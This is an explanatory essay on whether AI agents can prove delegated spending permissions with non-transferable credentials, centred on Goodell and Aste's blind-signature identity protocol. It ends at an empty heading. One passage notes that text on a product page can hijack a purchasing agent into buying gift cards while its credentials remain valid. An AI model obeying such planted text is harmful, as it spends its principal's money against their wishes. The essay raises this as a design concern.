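# Non-Transferable Credentials Without a Trusted Authority for AI Agents: Proving Delegated Permissions and What Happens When Agents Are Copied

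## What is a credential, and what would make one non-transferable?

A digital credential is a signed statement that its holder has some attribute or permission. Examples include a driving licence on a phone and a signed file that authorises a piece of software to spend someone's money. The issuer signs the statement, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier is the service that checks it before letting the holder do anything. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, uses the same three roles in its standard format for such statements, the verifiable credential. That standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), also allows the holder to be someone other than the subject of the statement, as when a parent holds a child's credentials.

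A credential is non-transferable if only the party to whom the issuer gave it can use it. People also use the term in a weaker sense, for a credential whose holder loses something by sharing it. Physical credentials such as passports are partly non-transferable because they carry a photograph and only one person can have them at a time. Digital files lack these protections. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025), a survey of the field, lists easy copying as a problem for every digital credential and offers no complete solution.

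The problem is more acute when the holder is an AI agent, a program built on a language model that acts for somebody. For example, a person might let a purchasing agent make up to 10 purchases a day, each for up to £20, at one shop for seven days. The person is the agent's principal, the party whose permission it carries, and the right to make those purchases is a delegated permission. The agent holds the credential, the shop verifies it, and the issuer could be either the person or the person's bank. The permission is worth at most £200 a day, or £1,400 over the week. The shop can check the price, place and date from a single purchase, but checking the daily limit means counting purchases, which requires a way to tell which ones used the same permission.

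### Signatures and identifiers

An issuer has two numbers, a secret signing key sk and a public verification key pk. In Slamanig's notation, the issuer signs a message m by computing σ = Sign(sk, m), and anyone can then run Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. In a secure scheme, an attacker who can get signatures on any messages they choose still can't produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. So the agent can't turn £20 into £200 without the shop noticing. The shop learns from a valid signature who made the statement and that nobody has altered it. Sporny and colleagues note that the signature doesn't show whether the statement is true. It also doesn't show whether the party presenting the file is the one that received it from the issuer.

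All this assumes that the shop has the right public key. Usually, a trusted body called a certification authority signs each public key together with its owner's details. An alternative is the decentralised identifier (DID), which its owner creates and which leads to a short document listing the owner's public keys. W3C (2022) announced DIDs as an official web standard that needs no centralised registry, and a revision, *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny and Longley, 2026), had reached the candidate stage by March 2026. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which each agent had a DID. The prototype kept the DID documents on a distributed ledger, a record that many parties can maintain together, and an agent proved that a DID was its own by signing with the matching private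 key.

### Bearer credentials and key-bound credentials

Many accounts put an identifier inside the credential. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) defines a credential as an attestation that links an identifier to an attribute. The W3C format makes the subject's identifier optional. If an issuer leaves it out and asks for no other proof, the result is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy. Sporny and colleagues compare it to a concert ticket and place it in low-risk settings, where it does little harm if several people present the same one. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), an illustrated primer, compares a credential that hides its holder's name to a wristband that a club gives out at the door. The person at the door sees your ID, but the bartender sees only the band. A wristband is harder to pass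 on than a digital credential, though, because a paper band usually tears when its wearer takes it off, while anyone can copy a file.

Agents commonly use bearer secrets. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that give anyone who supplies them access to a service.

A key-bound credential works only if whoever presents it proves control of a particular private key. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for credentials whose holder can reveal some items and hide others, describes how to do this. The issuer puts the holder's public key inside the credential before signing it. At the shop, the agent uses the matching private key to sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the credential, a nonce (a fresh value used only once) and the name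 of the intended verifier. The shop checks the issuer's signature on the credential and the agent's signature against the key inside. A thief who has copied the credential, or a dishonest shop that has kept the whole exchange, can't produce the signature the next verifier will require.

The protection works only if the verifier requires the holder's signature. Fett and colleagues tell verifiers to decide beforehand whether to require it, because otherwise an attacker could remove the signature and present the credential alone.

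### A key, an identity, a device

Binding a credential to a private key ensures only that whoever uses the credential has the key. The key is a number, and anyone who has that number can sign. An issuer who wants a stronger guarantee has to bind the credential to something else.

An issuer may try to make a credential non-transferable by tying it to the holder's name, to biometric data, or to a master secret used by all of the holder's credentials. With a master secret, passing on one credential means passing on the rest. Slamanig describes a version in which sharing a credential also requires sharing a valuable secret, but thinks it rather hard to implement.

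A credential could also be bound to a particular device or running instance. *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware*, by Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues, describes credentials whose key sits in a secure element, usually a hardware component, that must contribute anew each time the credential is presented. Celi, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) say the purpose is to prevent cloning or sharing. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, might do the same for a running program.

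A credential can be bound to a key without being bound to the holder's identity and other credentials or to a device. Suppose the purchasing agent generates a new key pair, sends the public key to the issuer and stores the private key in an ordinary file. The shop will turn away anyone who lacks the private key, but nothing connects that key to the person's name or to the agent's other permissions, and the file will work on any machine. In the prototype of Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, each agent kept its key and credentials in a wallet, which for simplicity was the file system. An "unbound credential" here means one with no provable tie to the holder's other credentials, identity or device, even if using it requires a private key. Goodell and Aste (2019), in *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture*, deliberately left such ties out of their design for people to protect privacy.

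### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a looser combination of parts than a person with a phone, who is one body with one device. The agent has weights, the numbers a language model learns in training; instructions, mostly in a text that developers call the system prompt; tools, the software it can operate; and keys. It may also have a memory of earlier steps. An agent instance is one running agent with all its parts.

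An agent's model and its private key can be copied separately. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues had external tools do the signing, because a language model can't do the cryptography by itself, and kept the private key in a wallet outside the model. Anyone who copies the wallet of such an agent gets its permission to shop, even without the model, but copying only the weights isn't enough.

Otsuka and colleagues separate four levels at which one can ask which agent this is.

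| Level | What it picks out | Typical evidence | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | Model card, hash of the weights | The language model, which many other agents may also use |
| Agent | A configured deployment, with its prompt, persona and tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | The model as set up to shop for this person |
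| Workload | One running process | Short-lived certificate for that process | The process now in contact with the shop |
| Delegated | Authority from a person or organisation | Access token that records the grant | Ten purchases a day, up to £20 each, for seven days |

The delegated level differs from the others, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a delegated grant. The permission "my agent may shop for me" therefore doesn't specify which of these holds it. If the process crashes and the operator starts another with the same prompt and wallet, the permission has a new holder at the workload level but the same holder at the agent level. The person who gave the permission would probably agree that the agent hasn't changed. If the operator instead starts five such processes at once, there is still only one holder at the agent level, which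 is more worrying. The shop can't resolve this by inspecting the processes, since Otsuka and colleagues point out that copies of a model checkpoint, a packaged program or an API key are cryptographically indistinguishable.

### Four events that "transfer" may mean

The simplest way to transfer a credential is to give it away along with its key. The purchasing agent sends both files to a second agent, which can then shop as if the person had appointed it. The purchasing agent normally keeps copies of the files, so the two agents end up sharing the credential.

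An agent can lend its credential without handing over the key. The second agent approaches the shop, receives the nonce and forwards it to the first agent, which signs it. The shop accepts the answer because the right key produced it. Binding the key to hardware doesn't prevent this. Slamanig notes that the owner of a device-bound credential can still lend the device to a relative or friend, and an agent that signs for others over a network doesn't even have to give up the device.

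Pooling is presenting several holders' credentials as one holder's. If the shop sells wine and asks for proof of age, an agent with permission to buy could combine its credential with another agent's credential for a principal over 18, and the two could pass as one customer who meets both requirements. Sporny and colleagues describe a similar problem with a single holder. A university issues four one-item credentials to someone who is a staff member in computing and a postgraduate in economics. The holder can then show "Staff Member" beside "Department of Economics", which falsely implies a staff position in economics even though both credentials are genuine. In pooling, the credentials come from different holders, so a proof that they all share one master secret would fail.

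Duplicating the holder of a credential has no human counterpart. An operator can copy a running agent together with its memory and wallet, which produces two instances with the same key, the same credential and the same record of having received it, although nobody has transferred anything. Here, a copy is any duplicate of an agent's weights or state, and a fork is a duplicate that keeps running and diverges from the original. If each instance keeps its own count, the two can make 20 purchases a day under a permission for 10.

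### Why unlinkability makes these events harder to notice

Many credential systems try to hide the holder's name and also to provide unlinkability, which means that nobody can show that two uses came from the same holder. Fett and colleagues distinguish three cases by who makes the comparison: one verifier looking at two visits, two verifiers matching their records, or an issuer working with a verifier. An ordinary key-bound credential does badly in all three because the holder presents the same public key at every visit. One workaround is for the issuer to supply a batch of credentials, each with its own key, so that the holder can use a new one every time. This keeps verifiers from matching visits but doesn't protect against an issuer that colludes with a verifier. Anonymous credentials go further by letting the holder prove possession of the issuer's signature without showing it.

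Without a stable key, misuse is harder to detect because each purchase looks like it comes from a new customer. A shop that keeps a stable key in its records could notice that key arriving from two networks at once, which may mean that somebody has given the credential away or duplicated the agent. It could also notice an eleventh use when only ten are allowed, or investigate when two different keys appear behind one order. Lending is hard to detect in any case, but a sudden change in what an agent buys might reveal it.

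The holder's anonymity depends on the anonymity set, which Slamanig defines as the users who could reveal the same attributes. If the purchasing agent has to show all its limits and no other agent has the same limits, the set has one member, and the shop can link every purchase regardless of the cryptography used.

### Meanings of "no trusted authority"

Designers of credential systems often promise to do without a trusted authority, and they don't all mean the same thing.

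Some people use "without a trusted authority" to mean that there is no issuer. Slamanig cites decentralised anonymous credentials, which use a distributed ledger in place of explicit issuers, and a later design, zk-creds, which relies only on identity documents that people already have. Whether zk-creds counts as having no issuer is debatable, because some office issued those documents.

Others mean that issuers exist but no single one that everyone must accept. One shop may accept a bank's signature and another a trade association's. Goodell and Aste use the phrase "no universally trusted authorities" in this sense. Threshold issuance, which Slamanig also covers, nearly fits this description, but every verifier still relies on one signing key. The key is split into shares held by n issuers, and k of them must cooperate to issue anything, so no issuer can act alone when k is above one.

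The phrase can also mean that there is no central operator, no company or agency that runs a platform on which everybody depends. DIDs aim at this, and it is compatible with a great deal of trust in issuers. In the framework of Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, participants from different organisations govern the ledger jointly, while the credentials come from third parties whom the verifier has to trust. (For the prototype they used a test ledger that the Province of British Columbia operates, so even the ledger had an operator.)

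A delegated permission needs an issuer. The purchasing agent may spend £20 because somebody allowed it to, and the shop has to recognise the signature of that person, or of a bank or other body that vouches for them. A designer can still hope to remove the single issuer that every shop must accept and the single operator that every purchase must pass through.

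## What did Goodell and Aste propose, and does it make credentials non-transferable?

Goodell and Aste, both at University College London, wanted to protect people against profiling and surveillance. They argue that everyone has a right to several identities that nobody can connect. They had in mind everyday activities such as using a library, taking the bus or going online with a phone. The "user" in their paper is a human, usually helped by a device, who may act alone or for an organisation.

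Goodell and Aste's design doesn't make credentials non-transferable, and they didn't intend it to. They accept that some applications may need strong protection against transfer, but they think requiring it everywhere would be dangerous, because the usual ways of providing it also make people easy to track.

### Eight constraints

Goodell and Aste set eight constraints for identity systems. Two concern structure. Designers should create as few control points as possible, which are places where one party can take over the system or dictate to everyone else, and they should avoid practices, including legal ones, that rely on them. Three concern users. The system shouldn't lend itself to mass surveillance or force anyone to trust a particular third party, and it should let users manage the links among their own activities. The other three are economic. No supplier should gain a monopoly, local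 businesses and cooperatives should be able to decide whom they trust, and services should be able to keep their own ways of working.

Goodell and Aste propose these constraints because they think powerful parties eventually take over control points, whatever the builders intended, so it is safer not to build them.

### Master keys, early binding and late binding

Goodell and Aste object to putting a master secret, which they call a master key, into all of a person's credentials, as Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya did in a 2001 scheme. The key lets the holder prove that the credentials belong together, so someone else can force the discovery of that link. An attacker who breaks into the holder's phone may find the key, or someone with power over the holder may demand the proof. Allowing people several master keys wouldn't help much, since a service could refuse to deal with anyone who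 didn't prove that their keys were linked.

This is a good argument against cryptographic proof of the links. But leaving out the master key doesn't fully protect a person, because anyone who seizes their phone will probably find all the unused keys in one place.

Goodell and Aste use "early binding" for systems that make transactions, attributes, identifiers or credentials provably related before anyone uses them, and "late binding" for systems that let users establish such relationships at the time of use. For example, a council uses early binding if it puts the same secret into a library card and a bus pass when it issues them. With late binding, the card and the pass start out unrelated, and the holder can show them together if a service has a reason to ask for both. Paper documents mostly work this way already. A service that is shown a passport on Monday and a library card on Tuesday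 may reasonably treat them as belonging to two people.

Late binding also proves less, because Goodell and Aste want it to be impossible to know or prove that two credentials went to the same person or device. A service shown two credentials together therefore learns only that the presenter can use both keys.

### The four parties

The design has four parties. A certification provider (the issuer) checks something about the user (the holder) and signs a credential. An authentication provider and the service the user wants to use share the verifier's job. The authentication provider checks the credential, and the service relies on the authentication provider's signature.

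Goodell and Aste give the example of someone who wants an appointment at a consular office that serves only people domiciled in a certain region. The person's bank is willing to certify the domicile. The consulate doesn't deal with the bank, but it trusts an authentication provider that does. The person can then prove the domicile without telling the consulate anything about the bank.

A go-between of this kind can easily become a control point. Goodell and Aste started from SecureKey Concierge, a system that let people in Canada log in to government services with their bank details. It kept the bank and the government service apart, but its operator knew which bank and which services each person used, and could charge for access or refuse it. Goodell and Aste wanted an authentication provider that would not learn who the user was or which service they were visiting, and they wanted users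 to be able to choose a different provider each time.

They also explain why one organisation shouldn't play two of these roles. If the bank were also the authentication provider, the user would have to go back to the bank for every visit to a service, and the bank could study the pattern of those visits. If the consulate were the authentication provider, it could force people to use a particular bank.

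### Blind signatures

The protocol depends on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s. The holder disguises a message, gets the signer to sign it in disguise, and then removes the disguise, which leaves an ordinary signature on the original message. Goodell (2025), in *A Protocol for Compliant, Obliviously Managed Electronic Transfers*, writes the requirement as

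b⁻¹(s(b(d), k)) = s(d, k)

Here d is the data, b is the blinding function, b⁻¹ removes the blinding, and s(d, k) is a signed copy of d that anyone can check with the public key k.

Here is a toy example using RSA, a widely used signature scheme whose real keys are hundreds of digits long. All arithmetic is modulo 33, meaning that only the remainder after division by 33 is kept. The signer publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret. The holder wants a signature on the number 5, so it picks the random number 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The signer raises 7 to the power 7 and returns the remainder, 28. The holder divides by 2 and gets 14, the same signature the signer would have produced by signing 5 directly. Anyone can check it with the public exponent, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The signer has seen only 7 and 28, and it can't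 work out what it signed because a different random number would have turned a different message into the same 7.

### The recommended protocol, step by step

Goodell and Aste describe several versions and recommend one for most purposes. They write [m] for a blinded message m. In the consular example, the recommended version works as follows.

1. The user and the bank agree on a series of time intervals, for example one per day. For each interval i, the user's device makes a key pair with public key xᵢ and private key xᵢ*, and blinds the public key. The user sends the blinded keys [xᵢ] to the bank with whatever proof of identity the bank requires.
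2. At the start of interval i, the bank signs [xᵢ] with a signing key that it uses only for that interval, CPᵢ. It posts the result on a ledger that the participating organisations share, without any other information.
3. The user asks the consulate for an appointment. The consulate sends back a nonce, y.
4. The user asks an authentication provider for all the certificates that the bank signed with CPᵢ, finds the right one, and unblinds it. The user now has the bank's ordinary signature on xᵢ.
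5. The user sends this signature to the authentication provider, proves control of the private key xᵢ*, and adds a blinded copy of the consulate's nonce, [y].
6. The authentication provider checks the bank's signature and the proof. If both are good, it signs [y] and sends it back.
7. The user unblinds the authentication provider's signature and gives it to the consulate, which can check that it is a valid signature on y.

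The user blinds the public key so that the bank can't tell which credential it signed, and blinds y so that the authentication provider can't tell which request it is answering. A user who expects to visit services several times in one interval, and doesn't want anyone to link those visits, sends the bank several keys for that interval.

In step 4, the user needs only one certificate but downloads everyone's to avoid revealing which one it is. If the user asked only for the certificate on [xᵢ] and then presented the signature on xᵢ, the authentication provider could link the two. Goodell and Aste suggest a compromise for large ledgers, in which the user reveals a few bits of [xᵢ] and downloads only the certificates that match. If a million people had certificates for the same interval, revealing 10 bits would cut the download to about 1,000 certificates, but the user would then be hiding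 among about 1,000 people instead of a million.

| Party | What it learns | What the protocol hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification provider (the bank) | Who the user is, what it is certifying, and how many keys the user submits | The public keys, and when and where the user uses them |
| Authentication provider | One public key, the bank's signature on it, what that signature certifies, and the time of the request | The user's name and the service |
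| Service (the consulate) | That an authentication provider vouches for the user's domicile | The user's name, bank and public key |
| Readers of the ledger | Blinded keys and the bank's signatures on them | Whose keys they are, and which credential belongs to which of them |

A consulate will probably ask for a name when it books the appointment. In that case, the protocol protects only the user's bank and the user's other activities.

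The signing key also reveals which attribute the bank has certified, because the bank has a separate key for each one. The anonymity set is therefore everyone whose keys the bank signs for the same attribute and interval. Goodell and Aste want issuers to make these categories as large as possible, and they say that services mustn't ask for combinations of attributes that would single somebody out. They also want the official list of signing keys on the ledger, so that everyone sees the same list. Otherwise, a bank could secretly use a special key for one customer and recognise that customer's credentials later.

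### Why blinding replaced revocation

An earlier version had no ledger. Each authentication provider needed a direct connection to every bank whose credentials it accepted, partly to find out which credentials the bank had cancelled. With 50 banks and 20 authentication providers, that could mean 1,000 connections. New authentication providers would struggle to set these up, and Goodell and Aste feared that the market would become a monopoly or a cartel. With a shared ledger, each of the 70 organisations needs to connect only to the ledger.

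In the next version, the user sent the public keys to the bank unblinded, and the bank signed them and posted them on the ledger. The bank could cancel one credential by posting a notice, or all the credentials under one of its signing keys by cancelling that key. An authentication provider could check its own copy of the ledger without contacting the bank.

The bank in that version knew which customer had sent each key. An authentication provider saw the same key when the customer used it, so the bank and the provider could together work out when the customer was asking for services. The bank could also expose a customer on its own by cancelling all of that customer's keys at once. If 12 cancellation notices appeared together on the ledger, any reader could guess that the 12 keys belonged to one person. Goodell and Aste point out that the bank might do this because it was dishonest, had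 been hacked, or was forced to.

Blinding solves this because the bank never sees the keys its customers later present. For the same reason, the bank can't revoke those keys, and Goodell and Aste specify a blind signature scheme that doesn't allow revocation.

The time intervals make up for some of this loss. The bank knows who sent each blinded key, so it can refuse to sign a customer's keys for later intervals. As long as authentication providers accept only the current interval's signing key, a credential that should no longer work will stop working when the interval ends, which takes at most a day with daily intervals or a month with monthly ones. But shorter intervals mean more work, since a customer who needs one key per interval would send about 30 keys a month with daily intervals instead of one.

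### Does this prevent transfer?

Binding credentials to each other, or to an authority that everyone trusts, is meant to make them strongly non-transferable, and Goodell and Aste decline to use it. They say in the paper that a system that needs non-transferability would have to achieve it in a different way. The abstract is easy to misread on this point. It says they don't bind credentials in this way "to achieve strong non-transferability", which could be taken to mean that their credentials are strongly non-transferable without the binding. The journal version, *A Decentralized Digital Identity Architecture* (2019), keeps this wording.

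Later work supports this reading. In the research agenda *Decentralised Trust for the Digital Economy* (2021), Goodell asks which uses are appropriate for "anonymous tokens without strong non-transferability". *Trustchain* (2023), which describes another identity system, bases its design principles on those of Goodell and Aste. One is that where a use requires strong non-transferability, the system should enforce it interactively and at the edge of the network, which makes non-transferability an extra for particular uses.

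The protocol leads to the same conclusion. In step 5, the authentication provider asks for a signature from the bank and proof of control of a private key. A thief who copies the signature without the private key cannot use it, so the credential is key-bound. But a user who gives a friend both the signature and the private key has given the friend everything the authentication provider asks for. Nothing ties the key to the user's name, phone or other credentials, which makes this an unbound credential.

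*SoK* (2024), a survey of trust in self-sovereign identity (systems in which people hold their own credentials), describes the more common approach. It says that credentials must be tied to their owner, and considers that someone might present another person's credential by stealing it or by colluding with the owner. The remedy is to put the owner's decentralised identifier in the credential and require proof of the matching secret key. This stops a thief who lacks the key, as Goodell and Aste's protocol also does, but a colluding owner can hand the key over. Using the same identifier in several credentials also links them, which Goodell and Aste were trying to avoid.

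Their offline version gives even less protection against transfer. A user who expects to be offline can ask the authentication provider beforehand to sign a one-time identifier with a time-limited key. The user later shows the signed identifier to the service, which checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used the identifier before. In the exchange Goodell and Aste describe, the service doesn't ask for proof of a private key at this step. The signed identifier is therefore a bearer credential, and whoever shows it first gets the service.

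### The alternative to strong non-transferability

Goodell and Aste expect different uses to need different degrees of non-transferability, and they mention two ways of adding it.

One way is to rely on something outside the protocol. An authentication provider could require users to keep their credentials with a trusted escrow service or in physical hardware that is hard to counterfeit, such as a two-factor authentication device. Either could make sharing harder, but both bring back parties that people have to trust. If all authentication providers required the same escrow service, that service would be the kind of control point that the constraints are meant to prevent. Hardware raises a similar problem, because Goodell and Aste want users to generate their keys on devices that they own and trust, with open designs that outsiders can inspect. Many tamper-resistant devices don't meet that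 condition.

The other way is for the authentication provider to post the unblinded signature on the ledger when somebody presents a credential. If the same signature turns up again, authentication providers can either refuse it or accept it and let everyone see that the same credential was used both times. Chaum's single-use credentials rely on a similar check. As *Anonymous credentials* explains, each has a random serial number, and a website accepts it only if nobody has shown that number before.

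Recording used signatures prevents or exposes a second use, but it doesn't show who used a signature the first time. Suppose a user has five credentials for the day and gives two of them to a friend. If the friend uses two and the user uses three, the ledger holds five different signatures, just as it would if the user had used all five. Recording therefore makes credentials non-transferable only in the weak sense that a holder who shares some has fewer left to use.

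How much a user gives up by sharing credentials depends on how many the user can get. Goodell and Aste assume that certification providers will issue single-use credentials in limited batches, for example at a certain rate. If the limit is five a day, the user and any friends can make at most five visits in total with the user's credentials for that day.

Goodell and Aste claim that distributed ledgers can provide an "alternative to strong non-transferability". I take this to mean that a service can limit how much a set of credentials is used without controlling who uses it. That may be enough for a library. They suggest that a library could take a one-time credential when it lends something and let the reader have a new one only when the item comes back. If a reader lets a neighbour borrow a book with their credential, the reader can't get a new one until the book is returned, and the library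 still has no more books out than it allowed for. This is not enough for a service that needs to know that the person in front of it is the one the bank checked.

### What people still have to trust

The design has no authority that everyone must accept, but the consulate still has to trust the authentication provider, which has to trust the bank. If the bank certifies people who live somewhere else, the cryptography won't reveal it. Blinding may make an investigation harder, since nobody can trace a suspicious credential to the customer for whom the bank signed it.

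Somebody also has to run the ledger. Goodell and Aste want it to keep working even when attackers have compromised a substantial share of its participants, but they assume the operators are a well-known group because they think good governance may need that. They leave it to industry groups and regulators to decide who may take part and on what terms. They suggest that a self-regulatory organisation could set the technical standard alongside government regulators, and compare this with the 2005 American share-trading rules that ended the New York Stock Exchange's monopoly.

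The design also relies on authentication providers not to collude with certification providers or services, and Goodell and Aste look to institutional policy to prevent it. They state this assumption for the version without a ledger, before they introduce blinded credentials. Blinding reduces the danger because the bank records [xᵢ] and the authentication provider records xᵢ, and they can't match the two by calculation. The authentication provider's record of [y] doesn't match the consulate's record of y either. The organisations could still compare times. If an authentication provider signed only one nonce at 10:14, and the consulate received its answer a few seconds later, the two could guess that they had dealt with the same person.

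### Uses they excluded

Goodell and Aste suggest starting with three uses: libraries, public transport and mobile data. A passenger could buy a batch of blinded tokens with cash and spend one on each trip, so nobody could link the trips. A phone could show a token to a mobile network every hour or so to prove that the customer had paid, without identifying them. In these cases, the provider mainly needs to know that somebody has paid or is entitled to the service.

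They don't claim that the design suits every purpose. Security clearances, some duties of public office and crossing an international border may require a person to have a single identity, although they want to keep such exceptions narrow and separate from the identities that people use in daily life. They say that public health and access to medical records may need a different design. So may some financial activities, because the law requires banks to know their customers and watch for money laundering.

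These exclusions matter for anyone who wants to use the design to control permissions. Passing on a security clearance defeats its purpose, whereas giving a friend a bus token does little harm if somebody has paid for the trip.

### What came afterwards

Goodell and Aste left a prototype and a formal security analysis of the design to future work. Two years later, Goodell's research agenda still listed the implementation of "anonymous, unlinked credentials" as an open question. Goodell also asked what limits such credentials have (for example, whether they would fail at international borders) and whether a system that issues anonymous money should limit how much a person can withdraw in a given time.

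Goodell later published related designs, mostly for payments. In *A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments*, Goodell, Toliver and Nakib (2021) describe digital money that a central bank issues and people keep on their own devices. They again use blind signatures to separate payers from their payments. They also rule out relying on trusted computing or secure hardware that restricts what people can do with their devices. This would exclude at least some of the hardware that the 2019 paper allows as a remedy.

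In discussing payment designs, Goodell and colleagues also note that an asset consisting only of a blinded signature can't accumulate state, because its holder has to return it exactly as it was created. A blinded credential for ten uses therefore couldn't itself record that four had been used. The holder would need ten separate credentials, or someone else would have to keep count.

*Private Electronic Payments with Self-Custody and Zero-Knowledge Verified Reissuance* (Friolo, Goodell and colleagues, 2024) formally analyses a protocol that replaces spent tokens with new ones. The protocol uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The analysis covers three properties: an observer of the public record can't tell which spent token a new one replaces, nobody can create a valid token without destroying one they control, and the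 total number of live tokens stays the same. These results are useful for digital money, but they don't establish that the 2019 identity protocol keeps users anonymous when its participants collude.

There is also a prototype for payments, a research system at University College London called Comet. Macpherson and Goodell (2024), in *Benchmarking the Performance of a Self-Custody … Digital Payment System*, worked on its speed, particularly how quickly a shop can get proof that a payment is legitimate. Comet doesn't implement the identity design either.

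Goodell's payment protocol, published in 2025 and revised in April 2026, treats transfer as a normal operation. The new owner of an asset supplies a fresh public key, and the old owner signs an update that names it. A notary service then records the update, which gives the new owner control. Money has to be transferable, so the later protocol doesn't supply the non-transferability that the identity design lacks. The paper doesn't discuss AI agents.

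## Could an AI agent use such credentials to prove its delegated permissions?

An AI agent could run Goodell and Aste's protocol, because ordinary software can do everything it requires of the user's device: make keys, blind numbers and answer challenges. An agent could use it to prove that a bank had given somebody permission to spend up to £20 at a shop. It would be harder to give the agent narrow limits, cancel its permission quickly or find out who is responsible for it. Goodell and Aste don't discuss agents, so the account below is an inference from the protocol they published for people.

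### The purchasing agent in the four roles

In the purchasing example, the bank is the certification provider, the agent takes the user's place, and the shop is the service. A separate company is still the authentication provider.

The person tells the bank what the agent may do. The agent makes ten key pairs for each of the seven days, blinds the 70 public keys and sends them to the bank, which signs ten of them each morning. For each purchase, the agent uses one of the signed keys to get the authentication provider's signature on the shop's nonce, as the person in the consular example did.

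The bank enforces the seven-day limit by signing no more keys after the seventh day. It enforces the daily limit by signing only ten keys a day, although this works only if authentication providers refuse to accept the same key twice. The bank adds no other information to its signatures, so it needs a signing key that itself means "up to £20 at this shop". The authentication provider needs a key with the same meaning, so that the shop can compare the limit with the price.

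The bank can't put the price limit in a separate credential. Goodell and Aste point out that it is impractical for one attribute to restrict another, because users can choose which attributes to show. If the bank certified "may buy at this shop" and "may spend no more than £20" separately, the agent could show the first and leave out the second.

A shop that delivers groceries will learn the customer's address anyway, so the protocol would mainly hide the customer's bank and what their agent buys elsewhere. It would hide more when an agent buys news articles or data, since the seller may not need to know who the customer is.

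A valid proof also doesn't show that the person wants a particular purchase. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent's credentials remain valid even when text it reads tricks it into following somebody else's instructions. If text on a product page leads the agent to buy ten £20 gift cards, all the signatures will still be valid.

### Who can grant a permission

Permissions need less central authority than identities do, because the person who controls an account or owns a resource can create a permission by granting it. A library, for example, can sign a permission to use its own database. Proving where you live, by contrast, requires a statement from someone others trust to confirm it, such as a bank or a public office.

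The shop still needs a reason to accept the signer's key, since anyone can make a key pair and sign a statement that their agent may use Anna's account. Anna could register her public key when she opens the account, and the shop would then rely on its own records. Or her bank could vouch that the key is hers, and the shop would rely on the bank. If the shop issues the permission itself, it only has to check its own signature.

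Signing directly reduces privacy. If Anna signs her agent's permissions with her own key, the anonymity set has one member, so blinding doesn't help. A shop could use one signing key for all its customers, but Goodell and Aste advise against having the same organisation act as issuer and service, because it would then have users under its direct control and surveillance. A large bank offers better anonymity, but its customers then depend on it for their agents' permissions.

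### Narrow limits and small anonymity sets

Goodell and Aste want issuers to use categories as broad as possible, but a careful person will want to give an agent a narrow permission. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers with purchasing agents. If it certifies all of them for "up to £20", each agent is anonymous among 100,000. If customers can choose from five price limits and 1,000 shops, there are 5,000 categories averaging 20 agents each, and a category for a small bookshop might contain only one agent.

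Limiting the permission to one named shop also lets the authentication provider learn where the agent is shopping, because the provider has to know what the bank has certified. Blinding the nonce was supposed to prevent this.

The bank could certify "up to £20 at any shop" instead. This would restore the large anonymity set, but a hijacked agent could then spend the money anywhere. As a compromise, the bank could certify a type of shop, such as grocers. I think this is the most serious conflict between the design and delegated permissions, because every limit that protects the person's money also helps single out their agent.

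Goodell and Aste also describe a version for spending tokens, which they think could suit aid programmes for food or medicine. The issuer creates interchangeable tokens on the ledger and signs the holder's blinded keys, which let the holder claim the tokens. To pay, the holder asks an authentication provider to assign a token to the shop, and the shop accepts the receipt. A bank could give the purchasing agent ten £20 tokens a day. All its customers' tokens would look alike, which would keep the anonymity set large, and the agent couldn't spend more than it had. But the tokens would work at any shop that took them, and an £8 purchase would use up a whole token unless the bank also issued smaller ones.

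### Stopping an agent early

Suppose the seven days run from Monday to Sunday, and at noon on Wednesday the person discovers that the agent has bought three things they didn't want. They can switch the agent off if they still control it, but otherwise they have to ask the bank for help.

Under the recommended protocol, the bank can't cancel Wednesday's seven unused keys, but it can refuse to sign the ones for Thursday and later. The agent could still spend £140 on Wednesday, but not the £800 it could otherwise have spent from Thursday to Sunday. This is also an inference, because Goodell and Aste don't work through what an issuer should do about a misbehaving agent.

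Shorter intervals would reduce the loss but make the daily limit harder to enforce. With hourly intervals, the bank could sign one key in each of ten hours. The agent could then spend at most £20 before the next interval, but it couldn't buy two things in the same hour. If the bank signed ten keys every hour instead, the agent could make 240 purchases a day. The bank can't adjust the number of keys to how many the agent has already used, because it can't tell which purchases were this customer's.

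In the version without blinding, a bank can cancel a whole signing key. If the recommended version allowed this too, the bank could stop the agent on Wednesday afternoon, but it would also stop every other agent in the same category. The bank would be very unlikely to do that to 100,000 customers over one customer's complaint. If the category contained only one agent, cancelling the key would work like ordinary revocation, so narrow permissions are the easiest to cancel, although they are also the worst for privacy.

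### Finding the responsible person

An agent has no legal standing, so a service will often want to know which person or organisation is responsible for it. Otsuka and colleagues treat a chain back to that person or organisation as part of a delegated identity. Unlinkable credentials hide this chain, so if somebody disputes a purchase, the shop, the authentication provider and the bank can't identify the customer by calculation from their combined records.

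Goodell and Aste want an identity system to keep audit records that explain why a request succeeded or failed. Those records could show that the bank had certified a permission of the right kind, but not which customer had it.

For small payments, the bank could guarantee every purchase made under its signature. The shop would get its money without knowing the customer, and the bank would risk at most £20 each time. But a guarantee doesn't help a shop that has to recall a dangerous product, or police who want to know who ordered it. A designer could include the customer's encrypted name in the credential, so that some authority could decrypt it in a dispute. Goodell and Aste note that such back doors are widely considered problematic.

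### Systems built for agents

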